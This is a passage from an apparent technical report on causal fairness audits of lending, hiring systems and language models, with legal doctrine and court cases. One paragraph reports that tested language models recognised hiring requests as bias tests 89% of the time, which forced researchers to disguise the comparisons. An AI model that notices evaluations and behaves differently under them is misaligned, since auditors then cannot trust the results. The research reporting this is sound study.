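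### What the E-value covers

Rajamanickam tests the direct effect with an E-value, a measure that VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It assumes that a hidden factor is associated equally strongly with race and with denial, and gives the smallest strength at which the factor could account for the whole effect:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the ratio between the two denial rates. Adding the direct effect to white applicants' rate of 9.5% gives an RR of about 1.196 and an E-value of 1.68. To explain away the direct effect, an unmeasured factor would have to be 1.68 times as common among Black applicants and make denial 1.68 times as likely. If the factor were more strongly linked to race, a weaker link to denial would be enough. For example, a factor three times as common among Black applicants would need to raise the risk of denial by only a third.

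The paper's standard for a reassuring E-value is well above 2, and 1.68 falls short of it. At the lower end of the interval, 0.1 points, the same formula gives an E-value of about 1.1, so a weak hidden factor would be enough to make the direct effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The E-value also doesn't account for the problem with hidden causes of finances. For the lender that rejects people without a credit history, the false direct effect of 7.1 points has an E-value of 1.55. This suggests that a factor could explain the effect only if it were at least 1.55 times as common in one group as in the other, or if its risk ratio with denial were above 1.55. The actual explanation is a trait that is equally common in both groups. The trait has the strongest possible link with denial, but under the E-value's assumptions, a factor unrelated to race couldn't explain any of the effect,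 however strong that link.

*Sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects* (VanderWeele and Chiba, 2014) offers a method for natural effects when an exposure such as race affects a hidden cause of both the mediator and the outcome. An auditor of mortgage records should use a method like this alongside the E-value.

### Credit scores, neighbourhoods and lenders

The public HMDA records don't include credit scores. Rajamanickam estimated them from the interest rate if the lender made the loan, and from the lender's stated reason if it refused. The estimated scores therefore depend on the lender's decision, which credit scores are supposed to help cause.

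Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants have identical credit. A lender denies 10 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black ones, and gives "credit history" as the reason every time. If the auditor assigns low scores to everyone denied for that reason and high scores to everyone else, the scores match the lender's decisions exactly. The estimated direct effect is then zero and the estimated indirect effect is 10 percentage points, although the lender discriminated directly. The errors in these scores inflate the indirect effect because they depend on the outcome. Rajamanickam expects score errors to shrink it, as random noise would.

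Rajamanickam also treats the neighbourhood as a confounder, but acknowledges that racial sorting may make it a mediator. Reclassifying it as a mediator would probably change the direct effect little. The direct effect compares applicants from similar tracts either way, and only the weights given to the tracts change. Because 92% of the applicants are white, the weights for all applicants and for white applicants are nearly the same. The total effect would become the plain gap, 7.5 points in the full data, so the indirect effect would be more likely to fall slightly than to rise. Rajamanickam expects reclassification to raise the indirect effect and lower the direct one, but the formulas don't support this.

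The estimates also combine all lenders in the state without adjusting for the lender. At Berkeley, women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people of both sexes, and something similar could happen with mortgages. If one lender denied 5% of all applicants and another denied 20%, the whole 1.9-point effect would appear if Black applicants were about 12 percentage points more likely than white applicants with the same finances to choose the stricter lender. A regulator therefore can't infer from a statewide figure that any particular lender discriminates. The data also leave out withdrawn applications, so they wouldn't show whether lenders discouraged some applicants before making a decision.

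### Finding comparable applicants

The paper's positivity condition requires only that both races occur in every kind of tract. The formula for the direct effect also requires that, for every combination of finances and tract found among white applicants, there are some Black applicants with the same combination.

Even when a group of similar applicants includes some Black applicants, it may include too few for a stable estimate. Suppose 5% of white applicants but only 0.1% of Black applicants have high incomes, small loans and little debt. In a sample of 2,260 Black applicants, that is about two people, and weighting the sample to match white applicants would give them 5% of the total weight. If a lender had denied one of them instead of neither, the weighted estimate of the direct effect would rise by 2.5 points, which is more than the study's estimate. A logistic regression avoids such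 jumps by extrapolating from other applicants, but its output doesn't show when it is extrapolating.

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization*, Ghoba and Colaner (2021) used national HMDA records from 2019 and tried to match each Black applicant's application with one from a white applicant of the same sex, in the same state, with the same type of loan and similar finances. They found matches for 339,849 of 362,652 applications, or 94%. The comparison excludes the other 6%, who may well be the people with the most unusual finances.

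The high match rate depends partly on wide brackets. Incomes of $55,000 and $105,000, for example, counted as a match. Narrower brackets would make the pairs more alike but leave more applicants unmatched. An auditor should report how many applicants go unmatched and how they differ from the rest.

### When nobody recorded race

Outside mortgage lending, loan records often don't include the applicant's race. US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask people applying for a car loan or a credit card about their race, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses.

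Mistakes in estimating applicants' race usually make the gap in denial rates look smaller. Suppose a lender denies 20% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants. If 80% of the people labelled Black are Black and the rest are white, while 95% of those labelled white are white and the rest are Black, the denial rates for the labelled groups are 18% and 10.5%. The auditor finds a gap of 7.5 percentage points instead of 10, even if the mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions.

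The address poses a further problem for a causal audit because it helps determine the race label and may also be a confounder or mediator. In a mostly white area, the method may label almost nobody as Black, so the auditor can't compare Black and white residents of that area even if both live there. The Black applicants it does identify will come disproportionately from segregated neighbourhoods. Asking a sample of applicants to volunteer their race, where the law allows it, would at least show how often the labels are wrong.

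### How common such audits are

*Towards Fair AI* (de Castro Vieira, Barboza and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on fairness in credit and found that none put counterfactual fairness into practice, which it attributes to the difficulty of specifying a full causal graph. More than 60% of the empirical studies used the same German credit dataset, and only two papers concerned mortgages. Rajamanickam attributes the review to "Alves" and describes it as a review of 414 articles that found no study applying counterfactual fairness to real credit data. However, 414 is the number of articles returned by the search, which ran up to October 2024, not the number analysed.

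Counterexamples already existed outside those 34 papers. Ghoba and Colaner had applied the idea to mortgage records in 2021. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) used loan default data from a public competition and a causal graph that the researchers drew by hand to simulate a domain expert's work.

Ghoba and Colaner's test of counterfactual fairness is weaker than the name suggests, because it mostly captures direct effects of race on a model's predictions. They trained models to predict approvals, then compared the predictions for the two people in each matched pair. One of their models, a random forest, gave average differences of 3.7 percentage points when it used race and 0.4 when it didn't. But the pairs have similar finances by design, so a model that ignores race is almost certain to treat both people alike. In Ghoba and Colaner's own graph, race affects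 finances, so counterfactual fairness requires those finances to change along with race.

*Peer-induced Fairness* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2024) proposes a causal method for auditing decisions such as credit scores by comparing applicants with their peers. The method is meant to tell whether a refusal results from discrimination by the algorithm or from the applicant's own limitations. The paper appeared in August 2024, before the review's search ended, so it isn't a counterexample published after the search.

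Counterfactual fairness audits of real lending are rare, but they exist. A later example is the master's thesis *Machine Learning and Counterfactual Fairness Analysis to Detect and Counter Bias* (Naeem, 2025), which applies counterfactual fairness to loan decisions.

### Software

Rajamanickam has released the mortgage study's code as CausalFair, a Python package for small lenders without data scientists. It helps users specify a graph, estimates direct and indirect effects, and calculates E-values. Until someone corrects the identification claim, users should assume the package's results are valid only if no hidden cause affects both finances and denials.

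The paper compares its results with those of SHAP, a common tool that divides a model's prediction among its inputs. SHAP attributes 0.8 points of the gap to race, while the causal estimate is 1.9 points. Nobody knows the true figure, so the difference isn't evidence that the causal estimate is better.

*CausalFairnessInAction*, a 2025 workshop paper by Mahajan, presents a more general package from Amazon. The user supplies the data and identifies which columns are protected attributes, mediators and confounders. The package then splits the gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects, which takes at most a couple of seconds for 50,000 records. It can also test counterfactual fairness for individuals, but this requires a full causal graph.

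The software can't check whether the graph makes sense. In Mahajan's example with the Adult census data, the graph treats country of residence as a cause of gender, an assumption carried over from an earlier paper. The software can also split differences in error rates, but only for models that leave out the mediators. On the Adult data, such a model gave everyone the same prediction, so there was no difference in error rates to split.

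In Mahajan's example of a model that predicts law students' grades, the package estimated the direct effect of race at 0.554 grade points and the indirect effect at 0.429. In its individual test, changing a student's race moved the prediction by only 0.001. The example has no confounders, so the individual changes should average out to the total effect, which is nearly a full grade point. The two calculations use different statistical models, and at least one of them must be wrong, so the gap doesn't support Mahajan's conclusion that fairness can differ between groups and individuals. An auditor who runs both should check that they agree before reporting either.

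### Observational estimates against an experiment

No experiment can check the 1.9-point estimate, because nobody can assign race at random. The closest substitute is to test similar methods where an experiment provides the right answer. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) does this with data from Microsoft. In December 2022, the company switched on a new Windows feature for a random selection of computers, while other users could choose to turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon estimated the feature's effects from the volunteers' data and compared the estimates with the experiment's results.

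Careful adjustment removed the bias for a general measure of performance and matched the experimental result. Every method failed for the outcome that the feature was designed to change, where the best estimates put the reduction at 54% and the experiment showed 43%.

Doubly robust methods did better than simple regression when Young and Dillon tuned the machine-learning models on separate data. Without tuning, the estimates could be as biased as a plain comparison of averages. Young and Dillon also recommend averaging several estimates and trimming the data by leaving out people who were almost certain to be in one group. Trimming helps with positivity, but the result then applies only to the people who remain. In a lending audit, trimming could exclude the applicants from the most segregated areas.

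The failed estimate was the wrong size but still passed the usual sensitivity test. The estimated effect was so large that a hidden factor as strong as the strongest recorded one could not have reduced it to zero. A better warning was that the recorded variables explained almost none of the variation in that outcome. Rajamanickam doesn't report how well applicants' finances predict denials, which would be a useful addition.

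Young and Dillon suggest testing effect sizes other than zero. For the mortgage study, a hidden variable associated with both race and denial by a factor of 1.40, well below the reported E-value of 1.68, could halve the direct effect to about 0.9 points. This reduction matters if a regulator or court has to decide how many applicants a lender should compensate.

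## Testing hiring systems by changing their inputs

An auditor who can submit applications to a hiring system can change one input, keep the others fixed, and see whether the output changes, instead of inferring the system's behaviour from past decisions. This tests the arrows that lead into the decision, even if nobody knows the rest of the causal graph.

Suppose the screening system in the invented case reads a box that applicants tick if they have a disability. The auditor submits all 2,000 stored applications twice, once with the box ticked and once without, and the invitation rates differ by 10 percentage points. Changing the work history instead changes the rate by 40 points. Hidden causes such as motivation can't distort these figures, because the auditor sets the changed input and keeps the rest of each file the same. If the system always gives the same answer for the same file, the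 auditor also sees both outcomes for each applicant, whereas recorded decisions include only one. The auditor can then count how many applicants lose an invitation because of the tick and how many gain one. But the auditor can't tell from this test whether disability led to the employment gaps, so the other 16 points of the original gap could still be indirect or spurious.

People are harder to test than algorithms. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that people who discriminate are often unaware of it. It cites experiments in which bystanders were less likely to help a stranger when others were around, yet insisted that the others hadn't influenced them. A manager also can't judge the same résumé twice as if for the first time. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote a well-known résumé experiment and the study of the health-care program described earlier, argues in *Biased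 Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (The New York Times, 2019) that human and algorithmic bias differ sharply in this respect.

### The résumé experiment on employers

Researchers usually test employers with fictitious applications. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a very large experiment of this kind:

1. They selected up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each of 108 large US companies, with each company's vacancies in different counties.
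2. They wrote up to eight applications for each vacancy, with randomly chosen schools, work histories and other details.
3. They grouped the applications in pairs and randomly gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A first name qualified if more than 90% of the people who had it were of one race.
4. They sent the pairs a day or two apart, to make detection less likely.
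5. They recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the 41,837 applicants with white names and 23.0% of the 41,806 with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other application details. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, and they expected about one of these to be a false positive. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, but these differences cancelled out on average.

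A single vacancy provides much weaker evidence. Suppose a manager contacts 30% of white applicants and 20% of equally good Black applicants. If four of each apply, the Black applicants will get at least as many contacts as the white ones more than half the time. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) adds that many of the employers in such studies probably discriminate but did not harm any of the fictitious applicants, whom they would have rejected whatever their race. If the hiring system is software, an auditor can submit thousands of different applications and find the ones for which the name changes the result.

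### The same test on language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design to fourteen language models. They created four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, past jobs, age and sex, and differed only in the name. The model received each profile separately and was told to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. The table gives the results for five of the models.

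| Model | Share accepted | White minus Black (points) | Pairs where only the white name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

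GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from 2023. They put the gap among human employers at 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues' main figure is 2.1. By that figure, GPT-3.5-turbo's bias was about as large as the employers', not larger.

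The last two columns contain information that the average leaves out. GPT-5.4-mini has almost no average gap, yet changing the name changed its decision in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of them. Race may not be the reason, since any change of name might change the decision in a borderline case, and some models give different answers to the same request. An auditor can check by resubmitting each file unchanged, then with another name from the same group, and counting how often the decision changes. Gao and colleagues don't report such a baseline. In their tests, GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in a companion test for sex, although the postings were the same and the profiles similar, so something other than the names probably changed between the runs.

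Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found less bias. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. Shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

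Vohra and Ravikiran also found several ways in which the test itself can produce or hide a result. When the models ranked four copies of one application with different names, they ranked all four equal every time. They also did this when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties reveal little about race. When asked what such a request was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore disguised the comparison by varying the quality of the applications. In these rankings, being listed first helped an applicant by 0.11 places, which was about as large as any group difference, or larger.

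One of their own checks seemed to show a penalty of 0.32 rating points against Black applicants, but the Black names had been attached to weaker applications. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01. They also planted artificial biases in the data to see whether the test would detect them. It reliably found the larger ones, but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

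### What a changed name shows

These experiments measure the effect of a name on a particular system. *What's in a Name?* (2024) stresses that this is not the same as the effect of race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, calls its lists of names a coarse proxy because names vary in how strongly they signal race, and they also suggest social class. Kline and colleagues checked for this problem and found no detectable difference in contact rates between names of the same race and sex, which suggests that employers were responding mainly to race. Auditors of language models can run the same check with many more names.

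*AgentFairBench* leaves out disability, which names don't signal. In the invented case, the auditor would need another signal, such as a ticked box, a request for adjustments or a mention of volunteering for a disability charity. A system might respond differently to each, so the auditor should test several and report the results separately.

Changing one signal also leaves the others in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites studies in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and in which the prose of anonymised résumés revealed the applicant's identity. Swapping the names on two otherwise identical résumés can't reveal a bias that the prose triggers. Likewise, changing only the disability box can't reveal a penalty for employment gaps.

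### Differences that identical résumés remove

Pairing identical résumés removes all differences in qualifications, including those that earlier discrimination produced. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, illustrate this with Duke Power, a US company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. Discrimination in schooling was part of the reason some Black workers had no diploma, and the rule excluded them even if they could do the job. Black and white workers with the same education had the same chance of a transfer, so a paired test would have found no discrimination.

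Bohren and colleagues therefore propose an "iterated audit", which uses three sets of résumés:

- Set A has white names and the work experience of white applicants.
- Set B has Black names and the same experience as set A.
- Set C has Black names and the experience of Black applicants.

The difference in experience came from an earlier field experiment, in which Black applicants had progressed less often than equally qualified white ones. According to the study's registration, Imas's *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (2023), 208 hiring managers each rated four résumés from 1 to 10. Ratings for set C were about 20% of a standard deviation lower than for set A. Almost all of this gap was between B and C, while the difference between A and B was small and not statistically significant. The managers knew about the earlier discrimination, but this didn't remove its effect on their ratings.

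In the invented case, the three sets would again divide the 26-point gap into 10 direct points and 16 from work histories, whichever graph is true. But to attribute the 16 points to earlier discrimination, the auditor would need evidence about why disabled applicants have more gaps in their work histories. Bohren and colleagues had evidence of this kind from the earlier experiment.

Discrimination can also occur before or after the step an auditor tests. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes that audits can't readily cover jobs filled through social networks, and that they examine single episodes rather than discrimination that builds up over a lifetime. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* reviews 12 studies that continued to the job offer and finds much discrimination after the first callback.

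Automated hiring can have several steps too. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used language models to write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés while varying the names. The names mainly affected the summaries' evaluative wording, which made later hiring judgments less stable. If an employer uses one model to summarise résumés and another to score them, the auditor should test the two together.

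### A generated population of applicants

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) combine access to the system with a causal decomposition of its effects. They generated 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Four language models scored the text from 0 to 100, and four vision-language models scored résumé images with and without a generated photo. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

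Yu and colleagues treat education and work experience as admissible mediators, and name and address as proxies. For both sex and race, they estimate a direct effect, an effect through qualifications and an effect through proxies. They identify five patterns in the resulting 120 sets of results. The patterns can overlap, and some results fit none of them. The table gives an example of each pattern for sex. Positive numbers favour men, and an asterisk means that the 95% interval includes zero.

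| Pattern | Frequency | Example | Total | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé doesn't state the attribute | 49 of 80 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | +1.08 | +5.25 | −6.21 | +2.03 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 | GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03* | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 |
| Qualifications only | 6 of 120 | Llama 3.1 8B, teachers | +0.98 | +0.09* | +0.05* | +0.83 |
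| Proxies only | 6 of 120 | Qwen2.5-VL with photo, nurses | +0.29 | −0.14* | +0.60 | −0.18* |
| Both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 | Llama 3.1 8B, software developers | +1.19 | −0.11* | −1.46 | +2.76 |

The second pattern is a good reason to split the effect. GPT-4o-mini gives male and female software developers almost the same average score, but men gain 1.63 points through qualifications and lose 1.66 in other ways. Most of the effects are small on a 100-point scale. The largest, 7.36 points, was the direct effect of sex when InternVL2 scored construction labourers with photos. Without photos, it was 0.14 points. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 such comparisons.

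### Direct effects of something the résumé doesn't state

The first pattern is doubtful because the text résumés in this dataset don't state the applicant's sex, so sex has no direct arrow to the score. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer sex from details such as names and education. But in their own graph, an effect through names belongs to the proxy route, and an effect through education belongs to the qualification route.

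The estimation method probably explains part of the pattern. To keep the calculation stable, Yu and colleagues sort first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and reduce seven levels of education to three, with associate's and bachelor's degrees in the same group. If men in that group are more likely than women in the same occupation and group to have a bachelor's degree, any benefit they get from it looks like a direct effect of sex.

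The method also has to predict scores for men with female-typical names, but the dataset contains few such men. When two variables are this closely related, a model may give them large effects with opposite signs, like Gemini's +5.25 and −6.21 for accountants. The auditor could measure the effect of first names without this problem by resubmitting every woman's résumé with a man's name from the same generation.

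### Why the graph is known

Yu and colleagues generated the résumés themselves, so they know how they were produced. They sampled sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey of employed people aged 18 to 44, and predicted years of experience from a second survey. They then drew first names based on sex and age, and surnames based on race.

In the generated population, Black and white applicants of the same sex and age therefore have the same mix of first names, and only the surname suggests race. This probably makes the proxy route for race weaker than it would be among real applicants. Real first names also vary with parents' income and education, as Kline and colleagues note, so family background could be a hidden cause of both name and qualifications, whereas the generated population has no such hidden cause.

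The differences in education come from the survey, and the rules for generating names don't establish that sex caused them. Sampling within occupations adds a selection problem like the one in hospital records. Sex and education both affect who becomes a nurse, so a difference in education between male and female nurses may not be an effect of sex.

### Splitting qualifications from proxies

The effect of better qualifications may depend on the name or address that accompanies them. Yu and colleagues therefore change the two kinds of mediator in both orders and average the results. Let s(q, p) be the average score men would get with the qualifications of group q and the proxies of group p, where m means men and f means women:

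Qualification effect = ½[s(m, m) − s(f, m)] + ½[s(m, f) − s(f, f)]

Proxy effect = ½[s(m, m) − s(m, f)] + ½[s(f, m) − s(f, f)]

The two effects always add up to the indirect effect, but averaging over the two orders hides any disagreement between them and doesn't show which mediator causes the other. Yu and colleagues' estimation formulas always start with the proxies, then use the qualifications of people with those proxies.

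The earlier table of credit records shows why this matters. Suppose a system penalises employment gaps by 40 points and ignores both credit and disability. The indirect effect is 16 points. The formulas above give 2.8 and 4.3 points for the two halves of the proxy effect, so the average assigns 3.6 points to credit and 12.4 to work history. That split is reasonable if poor credit causes gaps, but if gaps cause poor credit, credit has no influence on the decision and all 16 points belong to work history. An auditor should report both orders and both directions of the arrow, not just the average. The direction matters less in PopResume, because names don't affect education there, though a person's state might.

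### What carries over to real applicants

An employer that uses the same model with the same prompt and settings can expect similar scores for similar résumés. The effects in the table are harder to apply to its own applicants because they are averages over the generated population. If the employer's male and female applicants had the same education and experience, the qualification effect would be zero, however heavily its system weighted experience. PopResume's résumés also follow fixed rules, so they lack the unusual careers and varied writing styles found in real ones.

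It would be better to swap the names on the employer's own applications, because this measures the effect of names for the people who actually apply and doesn't require a causal graph. Splitting the remaining gap into legitimate and illegitimate routes requires a graph and the usual assumptions about hidden causes.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their method recovers a known bias. An auditor could test this before relying on the method's split between direct and proxy effects by taking five points off every application with a woman's first name, rerunning the analysis, and checking that the proxy effect rises by about five points while the direct effect stays the same.

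## What courts and regulators accept as evidence

Causal estimates of direct and indirect effects can help a court decide whether an employer meant to exclude someone, whether one of its rules does more harm to one group, or whether the employer can justify that rule. They are evidence on these legal questions and don't settle any of them alone.

### The legal questions

US and EU law each have two main doctrines.

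| Doctrine | What the claimant must establish | Is intent required? | Can the employer justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | The employer treated someone worse because of a protected attribute | Yes | Only in narrow cases, and never for race |
| Disparate impact (US) | A particular practice causes a disparity between groups | No | Yes, if the practice is job-related and a business necessity |
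| Direct discrimination (EU) | The employer treated someone less favourably on the ground of a protected attribute | No | Only under exceptions written into the legislation |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral-looking rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage | No | Yes, if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim |

The business necessity test roughly corresponds to asking whether a mediator is admissible. An employer that penalises employment gaps would need evidence that people with gaps do the job worse, and it can't get that from a causal graph of its applicants. Even an employer with that evidence can lose if the claimant identifies a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

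### Where the doctrines and the causal measures differ

Plečko and Bareinboim match the direct effect with disparate treatment, and the indirect and spurious effects with disparate impact. This works as a first approximation but fails in some of the most important cases.

Deliberately using a proxy for a protected trait is legally disparate treatment, even if the causal graph shows the effect as indirect. For example, an employer who wants no disabled staff could reject everyone with an employment gap, so that the effect of disability passes through work history. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), an employer had fired a 62-year-old man shortly before his pension vested. The US Supreme Court held that firing someone to save on a pension isn't in itself age discrimination, but left open that it could be if the employer used pension status as a stand-in for age.

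EU law goes further because it doesn't require intent. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, although a graph could show pregnancy as a mediator between sex and the decision. In *CHEZ* (2015), a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma challenged a Bulgarian electricity company for putting its meters six or seven metres up, out of reach, in a mostly Roma district. The court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin.

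An effect that the audit measures as direct can also be a matter of disparate impact. In the invented screening case, the 10 direct points could come from a typing test that the auditor left out of the graph, and a challenge to that test would normally be a disparate impact case.

Even a large and careful estimate may not prove intent. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjustment for 39 other variables, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid and still rejected the constitutional claim by five votes to four, because McCleskey had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Courts accept statistics more readily in employment cases, where a large enough disparity can support an inference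 of intent if the claim is that the employer discriminates as a general practice.

A total effect can also mislead a court. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then chose from those who had passed, and promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this overall result was no defence to a discrimination claim about the test. An auditor who reported only the total effect would have missed the disparity in the test, which was unlawful unless the state could justify it.

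A disparate impact claimant has to show what the employer's practice caused, but the causal measures estimate the effect of the protected attribute. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail unless the claimant can point to a policy that causes the disparity. In the invented case, a claimant could attribute 16 of the 26 points to the penalty for employment gaps without knowing whether disability led to the gaps.

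The direction of that arrow matters more if a single applicant claims that the penalty screened her out because of her disability. Under the EEOC's reasoning about the chatbot, her claim requires that her disability caused her employment gap. But she probably knows when she fell ill and when she stopped work, so the question may be much easier to answer for her than for 1,000 disabled applicants.

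### An incomplete regression can still be evidence

Courts were judging statistical evidence of discrimination long before anyone proposed causal fairness measures. The leading US case on omitted variables is *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), about the pay of Black and white staff at North Carolina's agricultural extension service. The government's experts ran regressions adjusting for education, length of service and job title, and found that Black staff earned $331 a year less than comparable white staff in 1974 and $395 less in 1975.

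The court of appeals refused to accept the regressions because they left out other influences on pay, such as differences between counties. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an omitted variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it. It added that some regressions are so incomplete that they are irrelevant. Claimants have to show that discrimination is more likely than not, but they don't have to prove it with scientific certainty.

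The Court also noted that the employer had listed many factors that might affect pay without showing that any of them removed the gap. An employer could answer this criticism with a sensitivity analysis.

*Bazemore* gives much less guidance on variables that should have been left out of a regression. One control was job title. If the service had kept Black staff in lower grades because of their race, adjusting for job title would have hidden part of the discrimination. A causal graph would have made this problem easier to see.

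### The personal rating at Harvard

In the Harvard admissions trial, two leading economists disagreed about such a variable. Peter Arcidiacono was the expert for Students for Fair Admissions, an organisation opposed to race-conscious admissions that accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants, and David Card was Harvard's expert. The variable was the personal rating that Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant for qualities such as leadership and grit. Asian Americans received lower ratings on average. Among applicants in the top tenth academically, 22.2% of Asian Americans received one of the two best ratings, compared with 29.6% of white applicants, 34.2% of Hispanic applicants and 47% of African Americans.

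Arcidiacono left the rating out of his admissions model because he thought race affected it. Card included it, arguing that it measured real qualities that the other variables missed. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020), filed on appeal, supports Card and argues that leaving out the rating increases the risk of omitted-variable bias.

A hypothetical college shows why the admissions data couldn't settle whether to control for the personal rating. The college admits 20% of applicants with a high rating and 5% of the rest, whatever their race. In group A, 40% have a high rating, and in group B 30% do, so the college admits 11% of group A and 9.5% of group B. A model that includes the rating finds no effect of race, and a model without it finds an effect of 1.5 percentage points. The same data could arise in two ways. If the officers rated everyone accurately, the college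 itself isn't discriminating and the right answer is zero. If the groups were equally strong and the officers wrongly denied a high rating to a quarter of group B's strong applicants, the right answer is 1.5 points.

The experts also differed on other choices, which the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) went through one at a time.

| Modelling choice | Arcidiacono | Card | The judge's view |
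|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included | Consider both |
| Recruited athletes and children of alumni, donors or staff | Left out | Included | Include |
| Six years of admissions | Pooled | Modelled separately | Model separately |
| Parents' occupation, intended career, staff interview | Left out | Included | Include |
| Effect of race may depend on disadvantage | Yes | No | Yes |
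| Estimated effect of being Asian American | Negative, significant | Negative, not significant | Slightly negative, significant only without the rating |

Arcidiacono estimates the penalty against Asian American applicants at about 1 percentage point. That is large because only about 5% of them are admitted, so removing the penalty would raise their chances by roughly 19%. He also finds that including the personal rating shrinks the penalty by less than half, so the rating was only part of the dispute. In the version of Card's model that the judge preferred, the effect was well below 1 point with or without the rating.

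The judge then had to decide why Asian Americans received lower personal ratings. Under Arcidiacono's model, the average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong rating, compared with 21.6% if race had played no part. Harvard offered no competing model of the ratings, and the judge accepted that the difference was statistically significant. But she concluded that most of the disparity probably came from real differences between applicants or from school materials such as teachers' letters. Among applicants with the second-highest academic score, 43% of white students and 37% of Asian Americans had very strong recommendations.

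This reasoning depends on which causal paths count as discrimination by Harvard. The judge counted only effects that arose inside Harvard's process, so a biased teacher's letter did not count even if it lowered an applicant's rating. Much the same effects would count under Greiner and Rubin's proposal to start from the moment a decision-maker perceives someone's race. The judge made this choice without a causal graph, and another court might hold a university responsible for relying on letters it knew to be biased.

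The judge also gave weight to testimony from admissions officers who had seen no discrimination. Such testimony is fairly weak evidence against unconscious bias, and she accepted that a slight implicit bias was possible.

Harvard won the trial and the appeal but lost in the Supreme Court in 2023. The Court ruled against Harvard's open use of race in admissions, so the decision didn't depend on whether the personal rating belonged in the regression.

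### Who bears the cost of an uncertain graph

In most civil cases, a court accepts a fact if it is more likely than not. Suppose a judge hears from occupational physicians and thinks there is a 60% chance that disability mostly came before the employment gaps. She will treat that order as established, and won't average the two graphs' estimates of 26 and 10 points or reduce the damages by 40%. If she thinks the two graphs are equally likely, the party with the burden of proof on that point loses.

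In a US disparate treatment case, the burden of persuasion usually stays with the claimant. If there is no direct evidence of intent, the claimant first shows, for example, that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her and kept looking. The employer must then give a lawful reason, but doesn't have to prove it was the true one. The claimant has to prove that it was a pretext, so doubt about the cause favours the employer.

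In a disparate impact case, the claimant has to prove that a practice causes a disparity, and the employer has to prove business necessity. The claimant normally has to identify the particular practice, but may challenge the whole process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. That exception could matter for a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of inputs.

Under EU equality law, if a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), men at a Danish company earned 6.85% more than women on average, under a pay system that employees couldn't understand. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to show that the system didn't discriminate. An employer with an opaque screening system might bear the same burden.

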